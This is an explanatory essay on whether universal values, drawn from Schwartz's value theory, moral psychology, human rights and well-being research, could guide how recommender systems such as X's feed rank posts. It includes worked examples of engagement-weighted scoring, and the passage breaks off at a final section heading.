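# Universal values as a guide for aligning recommender systems

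## What recommender systems optimise, and what a universal value would be

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person from a much larger pool, usually without a query. Recommender systems produce the feeds on social networks, the rows of films on streaming services and the lists of stories in many news apps. Most of them order items mainly by predicted engagement, where engagement means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, reposts and time spent. Researchers who find this unsatisfactory have proposed letting human values guide the order. But a single platform may serve people in nearly every country, which raises the old question of whether all of them share any values. Someone also has to turn a value into a rule or a number before it can affect a feed.

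### From a pool of posts to a feed

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that many commercial systems share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a person opens the app, a fast and deliberately over-inclusive search cuts the pool, which can run to billions of items, down to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model then scores each candidate for that person, and the highest-scoring items go to the top. Many systems then re-rank the items by comparing them with each other, for instance to keep one topic or source from filling the screen. Newspapers start with their own articles, music services with what publishers supply, and social networks with whatever their users post, but the later steps are much alike.

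The best-documented case is X, formerly Twitter, which published much of its ranking code in March 2023 and again, more fully, in 2026. According to the documentation that X (2026) released with the code, the system collects recent posts from accounts the person follows and adds posts by strangers that resemble what the person has engaged with before. In the 2023 version this came to roughly 1,500 candidates, about half of them from followed accounts, as Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, note. Filters drop duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen and posts containing words the person has muted. A neural network takes the person's history of likes, replies and shares as its input and estimates, for every remaining post, the probability of fifteen different actions, from liking and replying to blocking the author. The system then multiplies each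 probability by a weight and adds up the results:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here each p is the predicted probability that this person will take a certain action on seeing the post, and each w is the weight X has given to that action. The sum S is the ranking objective, the score the system is designed to maximise.

In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. By August 2026 X had cut the reply to 5.0. Suppose the model has two posts to order for one person, a provocative question about a local election and a photograph of somebody's new baby, and suppose it makes these (invented) predictions:

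| Post | Reply | Repost | Like | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election question | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.42 | 0.57 |
| Baby photograph | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The election question ranks first by a wide margin under the old reply weight, but the baby post narrowly overtakes it under the new one. The order flips at a reply weight of 5.5, although the posts and the person are the same. Li and Gao distinguish predicting a reaction, which is forecasting, from deciding how much that reaction is worth, which is a judgement by the platform.

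A single weight may have little effect on the overall ranking, though. When Li and Gao ran the August 2026 weights through their simulation of X, the new ordering of posts correlated with the old at 0.995. Presumably posts that draw one kind of reaction tend to draw the others too, so two posts switch order only when they draw rather different mixes of reactions, like the pair above.

Some weights are negative. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian-language article on the August release, lists −31.2 for blocking the author, −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post. The weight for reporting multiplies the chance that this particular viewer will report the post. That chance is on average over a thousand times smaller than the chance of a like, so it would barely affect the sum without a very large coefficient. Some users wrongly concluded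 that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's engineers added a note to the code the next day to correct them.

X also adjusts the scores after the sum. It halves the score again with each further post by the same author, though never to below a quarter of the original, and cuts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by a quarter. Finally, it moves similar posts apart. X gives up a little predicted engagement for variety, which is already a small decision about what a good feed looks like.

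These numbers change. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, a user who goes through each release of the code, reports that by December 2026 the weight on a like had risen to 0.708, and the penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested" had risen from 43.2 to 55.72 in four steps since August. Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes, as several readers objected under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026). The list of actions also changes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* credited the 2023 code with apparently ignoring pauses while scrolling, since ranking by pauses promotes things people cannot help staring at. X's 2026 list does include time spent on a post. Elon Musk said in October 2026 that the company was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading,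 according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

### What engagement stands in for

Platforms reward replies because they take them as a sign of value. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour in the ordinary use of a platform that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or somebody else. Engagement is therefore a measurable proxy for value, and the two can diverge for mundane reasons. If older people read more slowly, a system that counts reading time will overestimate how satisfied they are. A reply may express gratitude or anger. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users in which the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts at odds with a user's values than posts in line with them.

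The proxy also becomes less reliable with use. Once authors know that replies raise a post's ranking, some of them fish for replies, and a reply then means less. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure changes its meaning when people know that decisions depend on it. X has responded by labelling posts that push readers to reply. Predicted replies should not raise the ranking of a labelled post, although Mick could not confirm that the last switch needed for this is on.

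Li and Gao tested whether a platform could promote accuracy by changing the weights on the engagement it already predicts. They used the credibility of linked sources as a proxy for accuracy, in a simulation built on posts about the 2024 US election. Of the 2,083 weightings they tried, 74.3% shifted exposure further towards low-credibility sources. Changing the form of the score, so that a post was held back until the model predicted enough replies and quotations, helped much more. A simulation differs from a live platform, and a credible source can still be wrong, but the results suggest that adjusting the weights on likes and replies is a crude way to promote accuracy, and perhaps other values too.

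An alternative is to give a value its own term in the sum. Platforms already do something similar in places. Stray and colleagues mention scores for the credibility of a source, the diversity of a playlist and whether an item tends to inspire people. Adding terms still leaves open which values deserve one and how much weight each should have.

### Values, preferences and norms

Stray and colleagues define a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", a definition from value-sensitive design, a school of thought about building technology. A preference is a narrower, more fleeting desire for one thing over another. A norm is a rule of conduct that a group expects its members to follow. Someone may value learning, yet at midnight prefer a clip of two politicians shouting to a lecture on tides, while still following the norm against posting a friend's medical news.

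Feeds are built to account for two of these. Norms enter largely through moderation, which removes rule-breaking items before scoring. Momentary preferences enter through predicted engagement, but only roughly, since people also click out of bias, because they don't know what else is on offer, or because they have stopped expecting anything better. The midnight viewer's regard for learning affects the order only if it happens to show up in clicks or someone adds a term for it to the scoring.

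The definition includes groups as well as individuals. This matters because a recommender affects its users, the people who make the content, and people who never open the app. A music service that optimises only for the listener's next song may leave lesser-known musicians with too small an audience to stay.

Stray and colleagues tried to take account of all these parties when they drew up a list of values for recommenders. They merged four earlier compilations, held a workshop with about 40 people from companies, universities and civil society, and ended with about thirty values under six themes, among them privacy, entertainment, accuracy, tolerance and duty. Nearly all the participants lived in the United States. The organisers expected that bias and added material from elsewhere, including African philosophies that stress the bonds between people. They said they were not trying to produce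 universal values. Their list is a sensible starting point for an engineer, but it does not help settle which values, if any, are universal.

### Three meanings of "universal"

Someone who calls a value universal may mean any of three things, and it is easy to treat evidence for one as proof of another. The weakest claim is that it is a *recognised value*, which people in every culture understand and count as a value, whatever weight they give it. A stronger claim is that it is a *shared priority*, which people in every culture rank similarly against other values. The third claim is that it is a *binding value*, which holds for everyone, whether or not everyone accepts it.

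Respect for tradition shows that a value can be recognised very widely without being given the same weight everywhere. It would be hard to find a society with no idea that inherited customs deserve some deference, and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz includes tradition among his basic human values. But suppose a daughter wants to marry outside her family's faith. Most people in one town might think that she should give way, while most people in another think that her family should. People in both towns may understand the pull of tradition and the wish to choose one's own life, but weigh them differently. Stray and colleagues report that the importance of the societal values on their list, including tradition, differs considerably from one culture to another.

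The same difference arises in a feed. Take two posts, one by an elder explaining why marriage within the faith matters and one by a woman who married out and is glad of it. A system could score both posts for tradition and for freedom of choice, with labels that people in either town would accept as accurate, and the two towns would still want the posts in opposite orders. Recognising the values in a post gives the system terms to add up but not the weights to put on them, and the weights can decide which post comes first, as with the election question and the baby photograph.

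Whether a value is binding is a separate question, and a survey alone cannot answer it. If it is wrong to enslave people, it was wrong even in societies where nearly everyone accepted slavery. Nor does wide agreement show that a value is binding, since many cultures agreed for long stretches of history that wives should obey their husbands. A designer who appeals to a binding value claims the authority to override what some users want, and needs a moral argument for that value as well as data.

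### The problem of breadth

Even a value that passed all these tests might be too broad to use. Almost anyone will agree that a feed should do good, but that doesn't settle how to order two posts about a funeral rite, one by a villager who treasures it and one by a doctor who warns that it spreads disease. "Protect health" would put the doctor's post first and "honour tradition" the villager's, and either choice would lose the support of some people who had agreed on "do good". A rule such as "demote any post that one rater in ten finds insulting" would be more definite still, but people would argue about the raters, the threshold and the word "insulting". The more abstract a value is, the more people accept it and the less it helps to rank posts. Stray and colleagues deliberately made their list more specific than "do good" and less specific than particular metrics, but it has the same problem.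 It includes safety, but people dispute what counts as hate speech, and keeping users safe from it can conflict with free expression, which is also on the list. To guide a recommender, a universal value has to be specific enough to rank posts and general enough that enough people still agree with it.

There are five competing views on what should guide recommender systems. Psychologists who follow Schwartz hold that research across many countries has already found a common set of values, specific enough to describe what people care about. A second group looks for a common standard in the human rights that states have pledged to respect and in well-being, or what makes lives go well. Pluralists deny that any one set of values fits everybody and would let users and communities choose their own. A fourth group seeks agreement on a fair procedure for deciding what a feed should favour, rather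 than on a list of values. A fifth group starts from evidence about the people who use the feed, but its members disagree over whether to trust what users do or what they say they value.

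## The view that psychology has found a common set of values

Many recommender researchers think psychologists have more or less worked out what people everywhere care about, which could save the designers of a feed a lot of argument. These researchers build on the work of Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who published a theory of ten basic human values in 1992 and, with colleagues, a refined version with nineteen in 2012. Schwartz says people everywhere recognise these values, though they may rank them differently. He adds that the values support and oppose each other in much the same pattern across cultures.

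### Goals that hold across situations

Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, defines a value as a desirable goal that holds across situations, varies in importance and serves as a guiding principle in someone's life. Obedience can matter at school, at work and on a football pitch, whereas wanting prices to stop rising matters mostly while they are rising. One popular survey sorts people into "materialists" and "post-materialists" partly by asking whether fighting rising prices should be a national goal. When researchers asked about creating jobs instead, the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs question produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices question produced more when inflation was high. If a recommender stored such answers as a person's values, they might be out of date once the economy changed.

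People also trade values off. Going to church may serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, but it may also mean giving up some pleasure, novelty and independence. Whether someone goes depends on how they weigh all of these, so knowing that they care about tradition isn't enough to predict their choice.

Schwartz (2022) thinks these values are likely to be universal because they help people cope with three requirements of human life: individuals have biological needs, people have to coordinate with each other, and groups have to survive. Conformity, for example, comes from the last two. Schwartz explains in *Basic Human Values* that people can't deal with each other smoothly, and groups can't hold together, unless individuals restrain impulses that would hurt others. Self-direction comes from the individual's need for mastery and for some independence when dealing with others.

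This makes it plausible that societies with little contact would arrive at similar values, but it is much weaker evidence for these particular nineteen. *Toward a Universal Psychological Structure of Human Values*, an early version of the theory, started from the same three requirements but arrived at eight domains, including one called maturity. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) quotes Schwartz's 1992 remark that his way of dividing up the values was "arbitrary". It compares the values to a circle of colours, in which orange is real but someone has to decide where it ends and red begins.

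There is better evidence that the list omits no major values. Researchers in 18 countries added values from their own cultures that they thought the survey had missed. Schwartz assigned each addition to one of his ten values beforehand, and the additions correlated with the existing items as he expected. He accepts that no test can prove the list complete. The researchers had also seen the existing list before adding to it, which may have limited what they thought of.

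### The circle

The table goes round the circle in order, so that the last row is next to the first.

| Group | Original value | Goal | Refined values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Thought; action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
| Shared with self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure | Hedonism |
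| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by society's standards | Achievement |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (one's public image) |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and society | Personal; societal |
| Conservation | Tradition | Keeping up customs and faith | Tradition; humility |
| Conservation | Conformity | Not upsetting people or breaking rules | Rules; interpersonal |
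| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

Two of the refined values sit on borders. Face lies between power and security, and humility lies between conservation and self-transcendence.

The finer divisions between values can matter. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany that Schwartz and colleagues cite, people who cared about societal security were more likely to think that immigration had bad consequences, while concern for personal security made no difference. A feed with a single term for security would not distinguish a post about border controls from one about door locks.

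Schwartz ordered the values by asking whether one action can serve two of them at once. Defying a teacher can express both self-direction and a taste for excitement, so those two are neighbours on the circle. It goes against conformity, which is on the far side. Chasing promotion fits with wanting power but tends to get in the way of helping others. The circle reduces to two oppositions, one between openness to change and conservation, and the other between self-enhancement and self-transcendence.

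Schwartz and colleagues add two more distinctions that cut across the groups. The first is whether a value concerns outcomes for oneself or for other people or institutions. The second is whether it helps people protect themselves from threats or expresses growth. Growth values become more prominent when people feel less anxious.

The circle lets researchers make predictions about values they have not yet examined. If voting for a left-wing party correlates most strongly with universalism and least with security, its correlation with the other values should decrease steadily in both directions around the circle from universalism to security. A plain list would give no reason to expect any particular order. Schwartz reports finding the circle's basic structure in samples from 67 countries.

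### Why recommender researchers chose it

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used the nineteen values to rerank posts from X. They had many alternatives, including a catalogue of over two hundred thousand values, rights and duties, but no one could set that many weights. They wanted a set that covers the main axes on which values differ, so that most specific values are special cases of one on the list. Nineteen is also few enough to give each value its own slider.

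Their other reason was that the theory describes which values conflict. Designers need this information because a feed has only one top position, so promoting some posts always demotes others. They compare the theory with Alexandria, a library of values drawn from six systems, which is broad but doesn't show which values conflict. The list that Stray and colleagues compiled doesn't either, so designers who use it have to find the conflicts themselves.

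The system relies less on the circle than this suggests. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues give each value an independent weight and add up the results, so a user can set both tradition and independent thought to the maximum. They concede that their sliders hid some of the conflicts between values. Allowing users to combine competing values may not be a mistake, since both can appear in the same post. For example, a bride who wears her grandmother's wedding dress to marry outside her family's faith is expressing both tradition and independent thought. The theory helps designers anticipate conflicts, but somebody still has to decide how to resolve them.

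Others have made the same choice. In *Multi-agents based User Values Mining for Recommendation*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024) use the original ten values to describe people who read news and rate films. Doting (2026) uses them for books in *On the Same Page?*, arguing that no other framework has been tested as much across cultures. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) accept that there are reasons to criticise the theory but prefer it for its precision and breadth. All of them rely on the same body of psychological research, so their agreement shows that the theory is convenient for engineers but adds little to the evidence that it is true.

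### Rival lists

Schwartz criticizes two older systems. The psychologist Milton Rokeach asked people to rank two lists of 18 values each. According to Schwartz, these lists leave out tradition and power, and Rokeach had no theory to guide what he included. Geert Hofstede, who studied IBM employees in 53 countries and regions, proposed four dimensions for comparing national cultures, such as individualism. Most of his questions are about work, and his dimensions don't distinguish between individuals, so a recommender system that relied on them would give two people from the same country the same profile even if their values differed.

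Schwartz's theory covers anything that people treat as a guiding goal, while the newer rival theories cover only what people judge to be morally good or bad.

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, argue that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They take these problems from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do. In any joint effort, some people may take the benefits without contributing. The others can protect themselves by cooperating only with those who return the favour, so people come to praise gratitude and condemn cheating. Two men who want the same field can avoid a damaging fight if the weaker gives way to a show of strength, if they divide the field, or if they respect whoever had it first. Solutions of this kind give rise to bravery, deference, fairness and property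 rights, which join reciprocity, help for family and loyalty to one's group in the paper's list of seven moral rules.

Curry and colleagues predict that people in every culture will think these seven kinds of behaviour good, and they report support for this in records of 60 societies. They allow for an exception when one form of cooperation undermines a larger one, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa (2019), in *Mapping morality with a compass*, add that useful behaviour unrelated to cooperation, such as avoiding predators, does not count as moral.

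Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed moral foundations theory. They hold that people are born with a first draft of morality, which each culture then edits. They began with five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Morality beyond the WEIRD* (2023), by Mohammad Atari, Haidt, Graham and others, uses data from 25 populations to split fairness into equality and proportionality, which means reward in line with contribution. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.)

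The two moral theories differ on several values. Curry and colleagues object that Haidt and Graham's list has no separate entries for family, reciprocity, bravery or property. They consider care too vague, because helping one's child and helping a stranger have different origins, and they see no link between purity and cooperation. The lack of a link counts against purity only if morality consists entirely of cooperation, which is itself in dispute. The University of Oxford's *About the Lab*, a page about research on the cooperation theory, lists purity, sympathy, honesty and liberty as values still to be explained, and raises the question of whether morality involves more than cooperation.

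### What a feed would miss

Four values bring out the differences between the lists:

| List | Authority | Purity | Pleasure | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's nineteen | Commanding (dominance) and complying (conformity to rules) | No value of its own | Hedonism | Equality and justice together |
| Morality as cooperation | Deference | Absent | Absent | Dividing disputed things; reciprocity separate |
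| Moral foundations | Respect for authority | Purity | Absent | Equality and proportionality, separately |

Schwartz lists "authority" under power and uses it to mean the right to give orders, whereas Haidt and Graham use it to mean respect for those who have that right. A post in which a manager brags about how fast her staff obey her and one in which an apprentice thanks his old master would both be about authority, but few people would want to see more of both for the same reason.

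Suppose three more posts are waiting. A man describes how he washes before prayer, a woman shows the mango she is eating on a beach, and a nurse complains that a colleague who skipped half her shifts got the same bonus as everyone else.

The mango would score well for hedonism on Schwartz's list. Neither moral list includes pleasure, so a feed that used only one of them, with all weights positive, would rank almost any sermon above the mango. A streaming service that ranked films this way would have trouble recommending comedies. The moral psychologists didn't intend their lists for ranking content, but the lack of pleasure is a good reason for a recommender to start with a broader list.

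Schwartz's values fit the man's post less well. It would count as tradition, and perhaps slightly as personal security, since Schwartz's survey items for security include being clean. A user who turned up tradition to see more posts like it would also get posts about folk dances and family recipes. Moral foundations theory has a term for exactly what the man cares about. The cooperation theory could count his washing as following a local custom, which would miss its point.

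All three lists cover the nurse's post, but they classify it differently. She wants pay to reflect work. Moral foundations theory would put that under proportionality, and the cooperation theory would put it under reciprocity, as a complaint about a free-rider. Schwartz's refined list has one value for equality, justice and protection for everybody, so her post could be grouped with one demanding the same pay for all, which is nearly the opposite request. The classification also matters politically. UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* reports that people on the left give priority to care and especially equality, while conservatives consider all six foundations important and rate loyalty, authority and purity much higher than the left does. A feed built on care and equality alone would suit the left better and would leave out proportionality,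 which might appeal to both sides.

Even the broadest list has gaps that matter to a recommender. Health is not among its nineteen values. Schwartz and colleagues saw signs that health might be a separate value, but its place on the map shifted so much between samples that its meaning may vary considerably across cultures. The doctor's warning that a funeral rite spreads disease would have to be scored under security. None of these lists covers whether a post is true, either, so a fake cancer cure that a daughter shares out of love for her father could score very highly for caring.

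### From describing motives to promoting them

Schwartz has good reason to include dominance and wealth in his map of human motives, because people pursue them. But that doesn't mean feeds should show more of them. The philosopher David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century, when he noted that writers move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining how. For example, a landlord who gloats that his tenants are afraid of him is clearly expressing dominance, but a platform can't use Schwartz's theory to decide whether to promote his post or bury it.

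A designer who removed dominance and wealth but kept the other values would be choosing by their own moral judgement, when psychology was supposed to determine the choice. Another designer could use the same freedom to remove tradition.

Starting from a moral list instead doesn't help much, because wide approval of a practice does not make it binding. Curry and colleagues count seeking revenge as a form of reciprocity and cite records in which 48 of 80 cultures prescribe it. Their list also includes favouring one's own group.

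Jahanbakhsh and colleagues have a reasonable reply. In their system the theory supplies only the list of values, and each user decides how to weight them, from −1 to 1. Somebody who is tired of boasting can set power and reputation to −1. It helps that the theory includes unattractive motives, because users can only turn down what the system measures. They also suggest borrowing from social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. A platform could stop users from pushing a value beyond some percentile of what the population sees, which would make it hard for anyone to mute a competing value entirely.

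This answers the objection that the map endorses dominance, but choosing the weights raises the moral question again. Letting each user set them favours self-direction, one of the nineteen values, over conformity and tradition, and a community that cares more about conformity and tradition might want its elders to choose. A percentile limit bases what one person is allowed to see on what the population happens to see.

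The names on the sliders can also influence the choice. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues consulted a cultural psychologist and replaced some of Schwartz's terms with plainer ones, so that "self-enhancement", the group containing power and wealth, became "Personal Growth". In the refined theory, dominance, resources and face are in the self-protection half of the circle, opposite the growth half. People may well view wealth and power more favorably under the new name than under the old one.

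Some people will never adjust the sliders. If every weight is zero, all posts tie and the system keeps the platform's original order, so the default is the engagement feed. To set any other default, someone has to decide which motives should be promoted.

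## The view that human rights and well-being set the common standard

Schwartz's theory leaves open which motives a feed should promote. Some philosophers and lawyers would start instead from values that bind everyone. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that surveys can't identify such values, because people can be mistaken about what they ought to do. The two most popular candidates for a binding standard are human rights and well-being.

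### Agreement without shared reasons

In 1948 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose thirty articles include rights to life, privacy, free expression and freedom from discrimination. Forty-eight states voted for it, eight abstained and none voted against. The drafters came from China, Chile, Lebanon and the Soviet Union as well as the West, and they didn't agree on why people have rights. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled participants in a related UNESCO discussion saying that they agreed about the rights "on condition that no one asks us why".

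The political philosopher John Rawls later called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different religious or philosophical reasons. Gabriel considers human rights the leading candidate for such a consensus about AI. Some people support them because they hold life sacred, others because they believe in a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have a decent record of preventing harm. A Muslim and an atheist, for example, can disagree about whether God exists and still agree that a feed shouldn't expose their medical records.

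Since agreement alone doesn't make rights binding, their defenders also need a moral argument. Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, list the usual grounds: interests that nearly everyone has, respect for people's autonomy, and the dignity of human life. Gabriel argues that even someone who had discovered the true morality couldn't expect to persuade everybody of it, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who reasonably disagree. On this view, a platform also needs the consensus on human rights to justify applying them to users in many countries.

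Gabriel thinks that letting each system follow the principles of the society it serves works only up to a point, because some societies tolerate oppression and because decent people with different principles still come into conflict. Feeds also cross borders, so a post by a Pakistani woman about leaving her religion can reach readers in Karachi, Bradford and Toronto within the hour.

Human rights treaties mainly bind states, but in 2011 the UN's Human Rights Council endorsed guiding principles for business. Under these principles, companies should find out whether their products threaten people's rights, and prevent or reduce any harm. If they can't address every harm at once, they should start with the most severe, judged by how grave each one is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it.

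Facebook's record in Myanmar is the best-known case of a platform that fell short of this standard. UN investigators reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority whom the army was driving out. The company conceded that it had not done enough to stop people inciting violence there. A designer could conclude that a feed shouldn't spread such posts without knowing how Burmese users rank tolerance against tradition.

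### "Asian values" and the doubt about consensus

Critics have doubted from the start that the consensus is worldwide. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association asked how a declaration could apply to all human beings and not merely state the values of Western Europe and America. Much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule at the time and had no vote on the declaration.

The dispute returned in the 1990s as a debate over "Asian values". Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Mahathir Mohamad of Malaysia argued that their societies put family, order and community ahead of individual liberty, and that the West should not impose its own priorities on them. Asian governments took a milder position in a joint declaration in Bangkok in 1993. They accepted that human rights are universal, but wanted others to consider regional, historical, cultural and religious differences.

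The economist Amartya Sen replied that Asia is too varied to have one set of values, and that its traditions include tolerance as well as order. The Indian emperor Ashoka, for example, urged respect for other sects in the third century BC. Sen also objected to treating governments' statements as evidence of what their people value. Just before the governments met in Bangkok, more than a hundred Asian non-governmental organisations met there and endorsed universal rights without the governments' reservations.

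Prabhakaran and colleagues, who include Gabriel, make a similar case. They accept that Western states have sometimes used human rights for their own ends, but point out that anti-colonial movements, indigenous campaigners and the protesters of the Arab Spring have invoked them too. They borrow the idea of "relative universality" from the political scientist Jack Donnelly. Donnelly sees the declaration as a minimal response to threats that modern institutions pose to human dignity, which each culture can build on in its own way.

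These replies work well against the claim that rights are foreign to Asia. They work less well against the Bangkok position, which is mostly about how much weight rights should have relative to other values. A Singaporean may accept free expression as a right and still want public order to override it more often than a Californian would. People could therefore recognise the same human rights but disagree about how to prioritise them.

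The treaties give some support to this reading. In 1966 the UN turned the declaration into two covenants, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights. The United States has ratified only the first, China only the second, and Singapore and Malaysia neither.

### What rights can rank

Rights are hard to fit into a ranking objective, which trades everything off against everything else. Gabriel describes a right as marking out things that nobody may do to a person, even if many others would gain. Suppose a post gives a woman's home address and invites strangers to frighten her, and its predicted replies and reposts earn it a score of 4.0. If a designer treats privacy as one more term and subtracts 3.0, the post still scores 1.0 and ranks above the baby photograph from the earlier example, which scores 0.60. A bigger penalty would fix this case, but a popular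 enough post could overcome any finite penalty.

The alternative is to treat the right as a constraint:

maximise S(x), for x in P

Here x is a post, S(x) is its score and P is the set of posts that violate nobody's rights. The post with the address isn't in P, so its popularity no longer matters. Moderation already works roughly like this. But a classifier can only estimate whether a post belongs in P, and someone has to choose the cut-off. Gabriel suspects it may be hard to guarantee respect for rights in a system that learns by optimising.

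A constraint against violating human rights doesn't rank the posts that satisfy it. A recipe and a match report violate nobody's rights, so they tie, and most posts in most feeds are like them. Rating violations by severity wouldn't break the tie. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests how well language models' answers respect the Universal Declaration, a model acting as a strict judge rates any answer that promotes violence or discrimination from 7 to 9, depending on its severity. A platform could use similar ratings to demote posts by degrees, but the recipe and the match report would still both be rated harmless.

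Designers would have more guidance if they counted positive rights, such as the rights to health and education. According to Gabriel, negative rights, which protect people from interference, have wide support but give little guidance on which goals to put first. He finds much less support for positive rights in practice, though China's choice of covenant suggests that this varies by country. Positive rights can also conflict. The doctor who warns that a funeral rite spreads disease can appeal to the right to health, but the villager who treasures the rite can appeal to the right to take part in cultural life, which is in the same covenant.

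Human rights lawyers have a method for handling conflicts. Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may restrict expression only by law, only for certain purposes, such as public health or the rights of others, and only as far as necessary. A platform that borrowed this test would probably leave the villager's post up and show the doctor's warning beside it, since that protects health and restricts expression less than deletion would. The principle "do good" provides no test this definite. But judges apply the Article 19 test case by case, after hearing arguments, while a feed has to order hundreds of posts in a moment. It is also unclear whether ranking a lawful post fifth restricts anyone's expression, since nobody has a right to the top position.

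Rights may matter more for patterns across many feeds than for any pair of posts. Stray and colleagues mention recommenders that promote job openings. Such a system discriminates if it consistently shows women worse-paid jobs than equally qualified men, even if every advertisement is lawful. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025), a paper on evaluating recommenders, also connects legal and human rights with fairness, and calls for music services to give people access to what they enjoy even when most listeners have other tastes. An auditor with data on a million users could test for this kind of unfairness, though no single user would notice it.

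Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that rights leave gaps, including on collective goods, the distribution of wealth and non-human life. They claim only that respecting rights is necessary for an ethical system. A designer who agrees with them still needs a way to rank the posts that rights allow.

### Well-being as the aim

Nearly everybody wants their own life and their children's lives to go well. Well-being also comes in degrees, so a system could in principle rank any two posts by how much good each would do. For example, a photograph of a woman eating a mango on a beach might cheer someone up, even though it involves no right that a platform needs to protect.

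In 2020 the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, published IEEE 7010, a recommended practice for assessing how AI systems affect well-being. It covers twelve domains, including health, work, community, the environment and satisfaction with life. The team behind a product chooses indicators, collects data from users and others the product affects, and repeats the assessment as the product changes.

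Jonathan Stray, writing alone in the same year, documented two platforms that seem to have moved in this direction. YouTube began to use measures of user satisfaction around 2015, and Facebook added measures of well-being in 2017. In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favour posts that start conversations between friends, citing research that this was better for people than passive scrolling. The aim was sensible, but Facebook pursued it by giving heavy weight to comments and reshares, and comments were a poor proxy for it. Internal documents leaked in 2021 showed that Facebook's own researchers had warned that this weighting rewarded angry posts.

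Better proxies would not remove the disagreement over what a good life is. For the World Happiness Report, pollsters ask people to place their lives on a ladder from the worst possible to the best. Finland came first every year from 2018 to 2025, and Indonesia was around eightieth in 2025. The Global Flourishing Study, a survey of more than 200,000 people in 22 countries, also includes questions about meaning, character, relationships and health. In its first results, published in 2025, Indonesia came first and Japan last. Finland was not in the study, but Indonesia's position depends a great deal on the questions asked.

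The psychologists Hidefumi Hitokoto and Yukiko Uchida argue that the usual happiness scales lean towards a Western idea of happiness as personal achievement. They built a scale around happiness with other people, which includes making others happy and living about as well as one's neighbours. If a young man leaves the family shop to become a musician and his cousin stays to run it, a feed that promotes personal growth would favour the musician's posts, while one that promotes harmony might favour the cousin's. The well-being theme in Stray and colleagues' list has the same tension, because it includes both self-expression and belonging.

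A defender of well-being could reply that people disagree mostly about what makes a life excellent, such as achievement or harmony, and that hardly anyone counts loneliness or constant fear as part of a good life. A platform could therefore concentrate on not making people lonely or afraid. This is plausible, but it makes well-being a minimum standard, much like a right, and gives up the advantage of being able to rank the recipe and the match report. Keeping the domains separate, as the IEEE does, suits an assessment better than a feed, because someone would have to weight the domains to rank posts. The platform could also ask each user what is making their life better. That respects cultural differences, but the standard would no longer be the same for everyone.

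Well-being can also be too narrow a standard. Gabriel notes that an approach based on people's interests may overlook animals, the natural world and people not yet born. Stray and colleagues add that society may suffer if a system serves only individual well-being. For example, a feed that hid all news of a distant war might leave its readers happier but less able to judge what their government was doing about it.

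Ranking by what is good for people also raises the question of who decides what that is. A company that ranks this way has to claim that it knows better than the midnight viewer what he should watch, and it may have to monitor him closely to know how he is doing. Stray and colleagues give the example of a platform that infers that a user has a certain disease. Early information might help the user, but privacy is a reason not to make the inference at all. A compromise is to pursue well-being within the limits that rights set, which answers some of these worries but doesn't settle whose idea of well-being to pursue.

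### What governments have required

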